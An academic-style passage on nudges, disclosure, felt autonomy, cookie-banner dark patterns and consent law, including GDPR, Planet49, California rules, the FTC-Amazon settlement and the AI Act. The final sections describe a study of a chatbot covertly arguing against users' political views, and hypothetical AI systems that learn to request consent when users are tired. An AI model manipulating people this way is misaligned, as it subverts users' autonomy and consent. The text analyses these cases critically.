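Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Warning* (2015) with a hypothetical advance directive. They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to choose between comfort and longer life for five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Each form had either comfort or life extension already marked. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and others only afterwards. The warning said that another group had the opposite answers marked, so participants had little reason to take the default as advice. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing marked. The table shows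 how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort marked at first | Life extension marked at first | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First form, no warning** | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| **First form, after a warning** | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| **Second form, told after the first** | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can disclose defaults "with little diminution" in their effect. This understates the reduction, since the gap was 43% smaller among people who had the warning. But a gap remained, and it carried over to a form with no default. Unlike Halpern's debriefed patients, everyone in this study had to fill in a new form, so nobody kept an answer just to avoid the paperwork. More than three quarters of people in every group chose comfort as their overall goal for care. The defaults made no difference to that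 choice, perhaps because most people already knew what they wanted.

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar tested a fuller warning that explained how the default was meant to influence people. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. Some saw a sign saying that it came with whipped cream unless they asked for it without, and others saw a sign saying the reverse. With no warning, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it was not. With a second sign disclosing the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. In another experiment, online workers could complete up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.56 when all were preselected and 7.03 when only one was, and the warning made no detectable difference.

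The stakes in these studies were small. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, singles out a 2018 laboratory experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues because participants had more to lose. The default contribution to climate protection was €8 of their €10 fee. Some participants learned that the default might influence them, some learned that it was meant to raise contributions, and some learned both. The default increased contributions, and none of these disclosures significantly changed its effect.

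*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) later combined 117 effects from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but two corrections for publication bias removed the difference. This suggests that disclosure usually does not weaken a nudge much, though the evidence is mainly about defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 effects. Almost all the choices were hypothetical or had low stakes, and only two of the studies took place in the field.

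### Approval or helplessness

Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, take people's continued compliance with a nudge after a warning as a sign that they do not object to the choice it promotes. But people may also comply because the warning failed to free them from the nudge's influence, just as knowing about an optical illusion does not make it disappear. This matters for consent, because following a nudge shows approval only if people could have resisted it.

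An experiment by Steffel and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They told 817 people about a landlord who openly wanted tenants to choose energy-saving amenities, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. People chose fewer amenities when he wanted the tax break, averaging 7.85 compared with 8.91, so his motive mattered to them. But ticking the boxes in advance raised the overall average from 5.53 to 11.22, and the effect was about the same whatever his motive. If people had followed the default because they approved of his purpose, it should have worked less well when the purpose was selfish. Steffel and colleagues conclude that people are willing to resist a default but do not know how. Some people may have liked the amenities, but that would not explain why they chose so many more when the boxes were already ticked.

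Taking the default as advice explains only part of this. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. A warning may even make the advice clearer. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, people who received a disclosure thought whoever had set the default endorsed it more strongly. The same notice could therefore make some people more wary and others more trusting, leaving the average unchanged.

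Many people may also have missed the warning. According to Michaelsen, several studies asked participants simple questions about the disclosure, and only about half or fewer answered correctly. In two experiments led by Merije van Rookhuijzen, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. Suppose that a default has no effect on anyone who notices it and the same effect on everyone else. Disclosure would then reduce its average effect by only

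(0.67 − 0.40) / 0.67 ≈ 40%.

The default would still seem to work after the warning, even though it did not influence anyone who had understood the warning. Michaelsen adds that online participants depend on researchers for approval and sometimes payment, so they may treat a disclosure as an instruction. One notice told them that following the nudge would guarantee that the researchers could meet their objectives.

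Some warnings do weaken a nudge. When Erik Gråd and colleagues disclosed a default for donating part of a 50-cent bonus, the share who donated fell from 62% to 50%. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz found that disclosure weakened a message that encouraged people to pick a riskier lottery by saying others had. They think governments should not use a nudge that stops working once people understand it. This is a sensible minimum, but a nudge could pass the test simply because people cannot resist it even when they understand it.

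A warning can matter for consent even when it does not change the choice. An employer must at least tell a new employee about her pension deduction. If the employer adds that people tend to stick with defaults, this gives her a reason to check her decision, but not a way to undo the influence. Kiener's case of the television guest suggests that a person may see exactly what someone is doing to him and still not validly consent.

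Disclosure also benefits the person who nudges. In the landlord experiment, people who learned about the default's influence before choosing rated the landlord's conduct 4.98 out of 7 for ethics, compared with 4.42 among those who learned afterwards. They were also more willing to deal with him again. A seller could therefore earn trust by disclosing a tactic that still influences buyers who know about it.

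### Expected and felt autonomy

People expect defaults to make them feel less free. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, asked 455 people to imagine choosing green amenities for a flat. Some saw a list with everything already ticked, some saw a plea to think of the environment, and others saw a plain list. After reading an explanation of the technique, they rated how autonomous they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.36 for the ticked list and 3.89 for both the plea and the plain list. In a later experiment, participants did not expect to feel less autonomous when shown a message about what most people chose. The expected loss of autonomy from nudges was smaller when the explanation did not mention that people are usually unaware of them.

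People who face a real default report little or no loss of autonomy. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021), 454 people decided whether to spend another five unpaid minutes on a questionnaire. When neither answer was preselected, 45% chose the longer version, and when it was the default, 61% did. The groups felt equally autonomous. In a follow-up with 1,322 people, those who only imagined the choice expected to feel less autonomous if they had read an explanation of the default. Those who made the choice reported no loss, even with the explanation. But the default did not reliably change choices in the follow-up's full sample, so the follow-up is weak evidence about how people feel when a nudge succeeds.

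An average can also hide a loss. In the experiment where the default worked, it changed the decisions of about 16 in every 100 people. If each of them had felt half a point less autonomous, the average would have fallen by only

0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 points.

With about 150 people in each group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

Even a perfect measure of felt autonomy would not show whether people were autonomous. Participants rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself". A patient whose surgeon had lied to her might agree with that statement if she did not know about the lie. Similarly, someone who does not notice a nudge has no reason to feel controlled by it. Wachner and colleagues distinguish actual autonomy from the sense of it. That sense still matters, since people who feel controlled tend to be less happy, but the surgeon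 cannot defend his choice of which figure to give by saying that his patients feel free.

### Boosts and prompts to reflect

A boost trains a decision skill instead of steering a choice. For example, suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a false alarm to 10% of healthy people. Many people greatly overestimate the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. It is easier to imagine 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill and 8 of those test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. The chance is then

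8 / (8 + 99) ≈ 7.5%.

In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a computer tutorial that taught people to turn percentages into counts like these. They compared it with one that taught people to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the group taught to use counts did better straight after training and retained the skill better.

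A similar lesson could teach the heart patient to restate "90 of 100 patients survive" as "10 of 100 die" and to ask how many patients die with other surgeons. It would leave the decision to her, and she could use the skill with any doctor. But she would need the lesson before she fell ill, or at least before the surgeon wanted an answer. It also would not teach her how much a 10% risk of death should matter to her. And if hospitals relied on training, they might blame patients for misunderstandings that a clearer explanation would have prevented.

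Sanchayan Banerjee and Peter John developed the idea of "nudge plus", which combines a nudge with a prompt to reflect. Pajmon and Strle also use the term for involving citizens in designing nudges, for example through citizens' assemblies. Steffel and colleagues do not use the term, but it fits their method of weakening a default by having people state their preferences first. In one experiment, they warned people about a landlord's default amenities and had some of them write down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each. People who only read the warning chose an average of 8.46 upgrades when upgrades were the default and 4.07 when they were not, a gap of 4.4. Among people who also wrote notes, the gap was 2.4.

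The writing task may have driven some people away, and those who stayed may have been unusually careful. The published statistics imply that about 280 people remained in the groups that wrote notes and about 400 in the groups that did not. Another experiment avoided this problem by asking everyone to write notes, either before or after choosing. The default shifted choices by 3.5 amenities when people wrote afterwards and by 2.0 when they wrote first. Writing first therefore seems to weaken the default's influence, although it does not remove it.

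The person who writes the prompt can also influence the answer. Steffel and colleagues asked about both versions of each amenity, but an employer could ask new workers only why they might want to save. Even so, if a worker stays in the pension after considering both options, her choice is better evidence of what she wants than if she had only read a warning.

### Agreeing in advance

People can also nudge themselves. Bovens's dieter does this by putting carrots at the front of her own fridge. Workers do something similar when they join Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which they agree in advance to save more as their pay rises, and the increases then happen by default.

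This is actual consent, and it answers most of the complaint about someone else's tactics. But the agreement may also result from a nudge. Bovens suggests that fewer workers might join if they understood that the programme appeals to them partly because people mind giving up future money less than money they already have. People also change their minds, so a worker's agreement at 30 should not prevent her from leaving at 35. If leaving is easy and the employer reminds her that she can, her earlier decision remains a good reason to make the deductions, though she could still decide to leave and then put it off.

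A patient could also agree to a nudge in advance. The heart patient might tell her surgeon that she panics easily and wants him to put things as hopefully as he honestly can. He would still choose his words for their effect, but at her request.

### What most people approve

Bruns and colleagues report that solid majorities of Europeans and Americans support nudges, and support open ones more than covert ones. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, a default shopping cart was much more acceptable if the shop told customers about it. However, surveys often compare different policies, such as enrolling people automatically and giving them information. Michaelsen points out that people who prefer the information may object to the default itself rather than to its being covert. People also judge a nudge more favourably when they like its aim,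 so their approval of the method partly reflects their support for the policy.

Majority approval can help to justify a public policy, just as a vote can justify a tax that some people oppose, but it does not amount to consent from each person. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of the 1,000 employees in the earlier pension example approve of automatic enrolment. The other 200 could all be among the 370 who stay enrolled only because of the default, and their colleagues' approval would not count as their consent. In medicine, majority approval would plainly be inadequate, because other patients cannot consent to an operation on someone's behalf, however many of them approve.

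### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard protects people from officials imposing their own idea of a good life, but it does not specify when people should judge. Sunstein acknowledged in 2018 that it sometimes fails to identify a single best nudge. It works well for a driver who wants directions to a particular place or a smoker who wants help quitting, but less well when people would be content with whatever the nudge led them to choose. Halpern's patients were equally satisfied whichever directive they had received, so their satisfaction gave no reason to prefer one default to the other.

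Sunstein suggests that in such cases we might examine people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose for themselves. In Halpern's first study, most patients chose comfort when the form had no option already marked. This is a reason to make comfort the default if the form must have one, but it does not show what any one of the other patients would accept.

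A prediction that someone would agree is often called hypothetical consent. De Ridder and colleagues mention the suggestion that many citizens would thank officials for making a choice easy. Whether they would may depend on when they are asked. Wachner and colleagues found that people worried about defaults they imagined but felt no less autonomous after experiencing real ones. Citizens might therefore refuse a nudge in advance but be content with it afterwards, and it is unclear which response should count.

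Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody can ask the person what she wants. If a patient arrives unconscious, doctors have good reason to do what she would probably have wanted. But as with Saunders's organ donors, they are acting on a judgment about her wishes, not on her consent. The heart patient is awake, so a surgeon who is confident that she would rather hear only the survival rate can ask her how much she wants to know.

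## Consent screens, personalised influence and the law

People who visit a website often say yes to being tracked without making up their minds about it, whereas the heart patient decides about her operation before she consents. Visitors want to read an article, a box asking for permission to track them is in the way, and "Agree" is the quickest way past it. The design of the box therefore steers the consent itself. Researchers call a design a dark pattern when it steers users against their own interests and in favour of the designer's, and some laws now treat agreement obtained this way as invalid.

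### A cookie banner, element by element

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer and can read when he returns. European Union law requires his permission for the kind that track him for advertising. Suppose a news site's banner has "Agree" already selected and coloured bright blue. It has no "Do not agree", only a grey "Manage options" that leads to a second screen where he can refuse. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, studied each of these elements:

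- *Preselection* is a default, so a visitor who just presses "Continue" has agreed.
- *Aesthetic manipulation* makes one option more prominent, here by its colour. It works through attention, like fruit at eye level.
- *Obstruction* makes refusing take more steps than agreeing. One more click costs little, but the visitor cannot tell how many screens will follow.

Graßl and colleagues told 228 people in the United Kingdom that they wanted first impressions of the design of eight news websites. Each site opened with a cookie request, and the eight requests covered every combination of the three elements. The requests mentioned no benefit from tracking, but participants accepted it in 93.8% of cases, and only 4% of participants gave different answers on different sites. None of the elements had a detectable effect, and most people agreed even to the request with none of the elements.

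A second experiment, with 255 new participants, reversed the design elements to favour privacy. People agreed in only 53.2% of cases. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that they would refuse, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied those odds by about two and a half. Colour again made no difference.

Graßl and colleagues suspect that habit explains the first result. People have clicked through thousands of banners, and many websites have admitted only those who agree, so they may press "Agree" without looking for an alternative. There is also a statistical explanation. Doubling the odds of agreeing would raise agreement from 50% to 67%. If 94% of people agree already, the new odds are

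2 × (0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 31 to 1, or about 97%.

A nudge of the same strength would therefore be hard to detect. The best estimate for obstruction was almost the same in the first experiment as in the second, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero effect. So the first experiment is poor evidence that dark patterns don't work.

Habit may still explain part of the difference. If preselection and obstruction had the effects measured in the second experiment, together they would reduce agreement from 94% to about 73%, and most of the sites did not have both. Unfamiliar banners may have made people look more carefully on every site. The two groups of participants may also have differed.

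Some people seem to have refused by accident. Participants misremembered 15.3% of their decisions in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first. A banner that favours privacy can therefore bypass deliberation as much as a dark pattern does. But someone who refuses by accident keeps the right not to be tracked and can waive it later, while a company that relies on an accidental "Agree" tracks the user without permission.

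Even the plain banner was a poor way to get informed consent. In the first experiment, people said they had read the request completely in 10% of cases and not at all in 40%. They also felt little control over their data, averaging 32 on a scale from 0 to 100, although the slider started at "Not at all", which may itself have acted as a default. Yet they felt slightly more in control when refusing took an extra step. Graßl and colleagues suggest that the words "Manage options" created this feeling.

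### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested designs that seemed to put people's money at stake. They told American adults that they had been signed up for a data-protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. Some participants had a plain choice between accepting and declining.

The mild version offered two choices, "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already ticked, and "Other options". To refuse, people had to choose "Other options" and then state that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. On a last screen, pressing "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan. The figures come from Strahilevitz (2022), a presentation with the same title as the study.

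| | Plain choice | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the plan** | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| **Accepted, counting people who left as refusing** | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| **Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free)** | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Based on the second row's figures, at least 56% of people who accepted the mild version (14 of every 25) would have refused a plain offer. For the aggressive version, the share is 70% (26 of 37), compared with 43% for the pension default.

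Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns more insidious than aggressive ones. The mild version more than doubled acceptance, although people felt almost as free as before. The aggressive version made people angry, and 11.1% of them left the survey, compared with 1.5% for the mild version. A company can thus use mild dark patterns to gain customers without annoying many others.

In a second experiment with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz asked some participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes, which meant accepting it. Half of those who accepted did not realise they had done so, and therefore had not agreed to anything, like the workers who never read the letter about their pension.

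Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 reduced acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance. This might mean people were not weighing the cost. But the first month was free, and 74% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would actually have cancelled.

In an experiment described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz and three colleagues recruited more than 1,700 Americans to sign up for an imitation streaming service and told half of them to choose the most private setting every time. According to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, the instruction gave people some protection, but dark patterns still led many to give up data. The result counts against the idea that nudges affect only people without a firm preference, although a goal set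 by a researcher may be weaker than a goal people set themselves.

The evidence is less clear on who is most at risk. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high-school education, but only from 17.8% to 22% among graduates. In the streaming experiment, dark patterns affected people at all levels of education and income.

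### Legal tests of consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this standard to a German company's online lottery in *Planet49* (2019). The entry form had two boxes, and players had to tick the first, which let sponsors contact them with offers, to enter. The second was already ticked and let the company track their behaviour on advertisers' websites.

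The Court held that leaving the second box ticked was not valid consent. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough either, because consent has to be specific to the cookies. According to the press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019), the company also had to tell players how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them.

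The ruling is easy to defend, because a ticked box looks the same whether the player agreed or never noticed it, so the company cannot tell from the box that it has permission. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) adds in its summary of the law that the organisation must be able to prove that someone agreed, and that they may withdraw consent at any time.

The player had to tick the first box himself to enter the lottery, which raises the question of whether he consented voluntarily. The GDPR requires "utmost account" to be taken of whether a service depends on consent to data processing that it does not need. A player who would happily trade his address for a chance to win may still agree freely, since he loses little by skipping the lottery. It would be harder to say this of someone who needs a website for work. To exclude particular sponsors, players had to go through a list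 of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link.

Requiring a click rules out preselected consent, but designers can still use colour or extra steps to steer people. Someone who clicks a bright blue "Agree" button out of habit has still acted. Graßl and colleagues think many dark patterns breach the GDPR's fairness requirement, but they find it too vague to enforce easily. The EU's later Digital Services Act prohibits deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms. This ban would not have helped the people who agreed to the plain banner without reading it, which is why Graßl and colleagues would prefer a single browser setting.

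The European Commission proposed a law in 2017 that could have required websites to respect such a browser setting, but abandoned it in 2025. In November 2025 it proposed new rules that would require websites to offer one-click refusal, wait at least six months before asking again and eventually accept a choice made in the browser. It also consulted the public that year on a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns more broadly. A browser setting would spare people most of the banners, but it would also give browser makers control over an important default.

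Under California's privacy law, as Strahilevitz quotes it, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". The law defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. The company need not have lied, which matters because obstruction and repeated requests can work without false statements.

The words "obtained through" are hard to apply to individual customers. If 25 in 100 people accept a manipulative offer and 11 would have accepted a plain one, the design may have obtained only the other 14 agreements, and the company cannot tell which customers these are. It is reasonable to treat all 25 agreements as unreliable, because asking the 11 again inconveniences them only slightly, while assuming that the 14 consented means taking something from them without permission.

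Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry test. Refusing should take no more steps than accepting, and a site that shows "Are you sure?" after a refusal should also show it after an acceptance. He would make exceptions for options that few people want. The test is easy to apply because a regulator can count clicks without knowing what users were thinking. But a symmetrical banner can still confuse users. Strahilevitz's team has found that California's rules are working, although companies are inventing patterns that the rules do not cover. He helped to write those rules, so an independent check would be useful.

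US federal law requires clear disclosure, express consent and simple cancellation for online subscriptions, as the law firm Keller and Heckman explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to settle for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, but told Smith (2025), a journalist at *Fortune*, that it had always followed the law. The FTC estimates that the practices affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each.

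Amazon also had to replace a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The wording made refusal sound like giving something up and didn't mention the membership fee. A plain "No" would let a customer refuse without first working out what she was refusing. The settlement also requires Amazon to let people cancel by the same method they used to join, which is close to Strahilevitz's idea of symmetry.

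### Presentation that adapts to each user

Everyone who entered the Planet49 lottery saw the same ticked box, but software can show each visitor the version most likely to influence that person. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) described the fear that companies would use personalised advertisements to exploit people's weaknesses. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave the name "hypernudge" to choice architecture that uses large amounts of data to adapt continuously to each user. Such a system changes what a person sees according to her earlier responses, and also uses those responses to steer others.

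Personalisation can make a design more effective without making any version of it stronger. Suppose a site has 500 hurried visitors and 500 cautious ones. A banner that hides the refusal button gets agreement from 60% of the hurried visitors and 30% of the cautious ones. A banner with a reassuring privacy promise gets 30% and 60%. Whichever banner the site shows to everyone,

500 × 0.60 + 500 × 0.30 = 450 people agree.

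If a site shows each group the banner that works better on them, 600 visitors agree. Visitors would find this hard to detect because each sees only one banner. A regulator who checked only the second banner would miss the first.

Personalisation can also help people. A consent form could explain a treatment in simpler words to a patient who finds percentages difficult, and check that she has understood. But a system that keeps whatever gets the most people to agree may learn to ask them when they are tired, without being told to.

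Yeung worries partly that influence becomes more powerful when people cannot see it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. To stay hidden, the chatbot could raise the subject only rarely and briefly, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. Even so, users rated it as slightly more biased than an ordinary chatbot. The experiment weakens the fear that companies can secretly change people's opinions on a large scale, although the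 chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained and participants knew they were in a study. But the experiment tested argument rather than choice architecture, which doesn't have to wait for an opening or change anyone's opinion. A consent banner appears to every visitor, and a ticked box can get their agreement whatever they think.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Zuiderveen Borgesius contrasts laws that empower people, by requiring companies to ask for their consent, with laws that protect people whatever they agree to. The EU's AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence according to risk, does the latter by banning some manipulative systems. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers a system only if it meets every condition in the table. The right-hand column shows how the conditions apply to an AI system that gives each visitor the cookie banner most likely to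 make them agree.

| What the ban requires | Does the adaptive banner meet it? |
|---|---|
| **A technique that is subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive** | Disputable, since visitors see the banner but not why they got that version |
| **The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour** | Probably, if it changes many people's answers |
| **An appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision** | Yes, if it hides the refusal or misleads people about tracking |
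| **A decision the person would not otherwise have made** | Yes for some visitors, but hard to prove for any one of them |
| **Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, to that person or others** | Probably not from ordinary advertising cookies |

The first two conditions fit together awkwardly. Distorting behaviour is enough for one, even if nobody intended it. Yet under the other, a technique that is neither subliminal nor deceptive must be "purposefully" manipulative. If a program tests thousands of banners and keeps the one that gets the most clicks, its designers can say that they never chose to manipulate anyone. A regulator could answer that they chose the goal and let the program find the means. The Act does not define manipulation, so philosophers' disagreements about hidden influence, trickery and indifference to reasons could become disagreements about what the law forbids.

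The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than California's rule. Under California's rule, a person's agreement may not count as consent even if no harm follows, whereas the AI Act's ban is meant for systems that are too dangerous to use. Someone tricked by a banner into accepting advertising cookies may therefore have given no valid consent, even though the AI Act does not ban the system that tricked him.

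Health chatbots can raise both questions. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analyse a chatbot for stroke survivors that answers questions, monitors their recovery and nudges them to follow medical advice. They note that such a chatbot usually needs the patient's explicit consent to use her health data. A reminder to take her tablets doesn't distort her decision if she wants to take them. But suppose the chatbot learns that she agrees to share more data late in the evening, when she is tired, and starts asking then. If the data went only to a well-run research project, she might suffer no significant harm, in which case the ban would not apply. She could still complain about how the chatbot got her agreement, just as the heart patient could if her surgeon had waited to ask for consent until she was too tired to argue.
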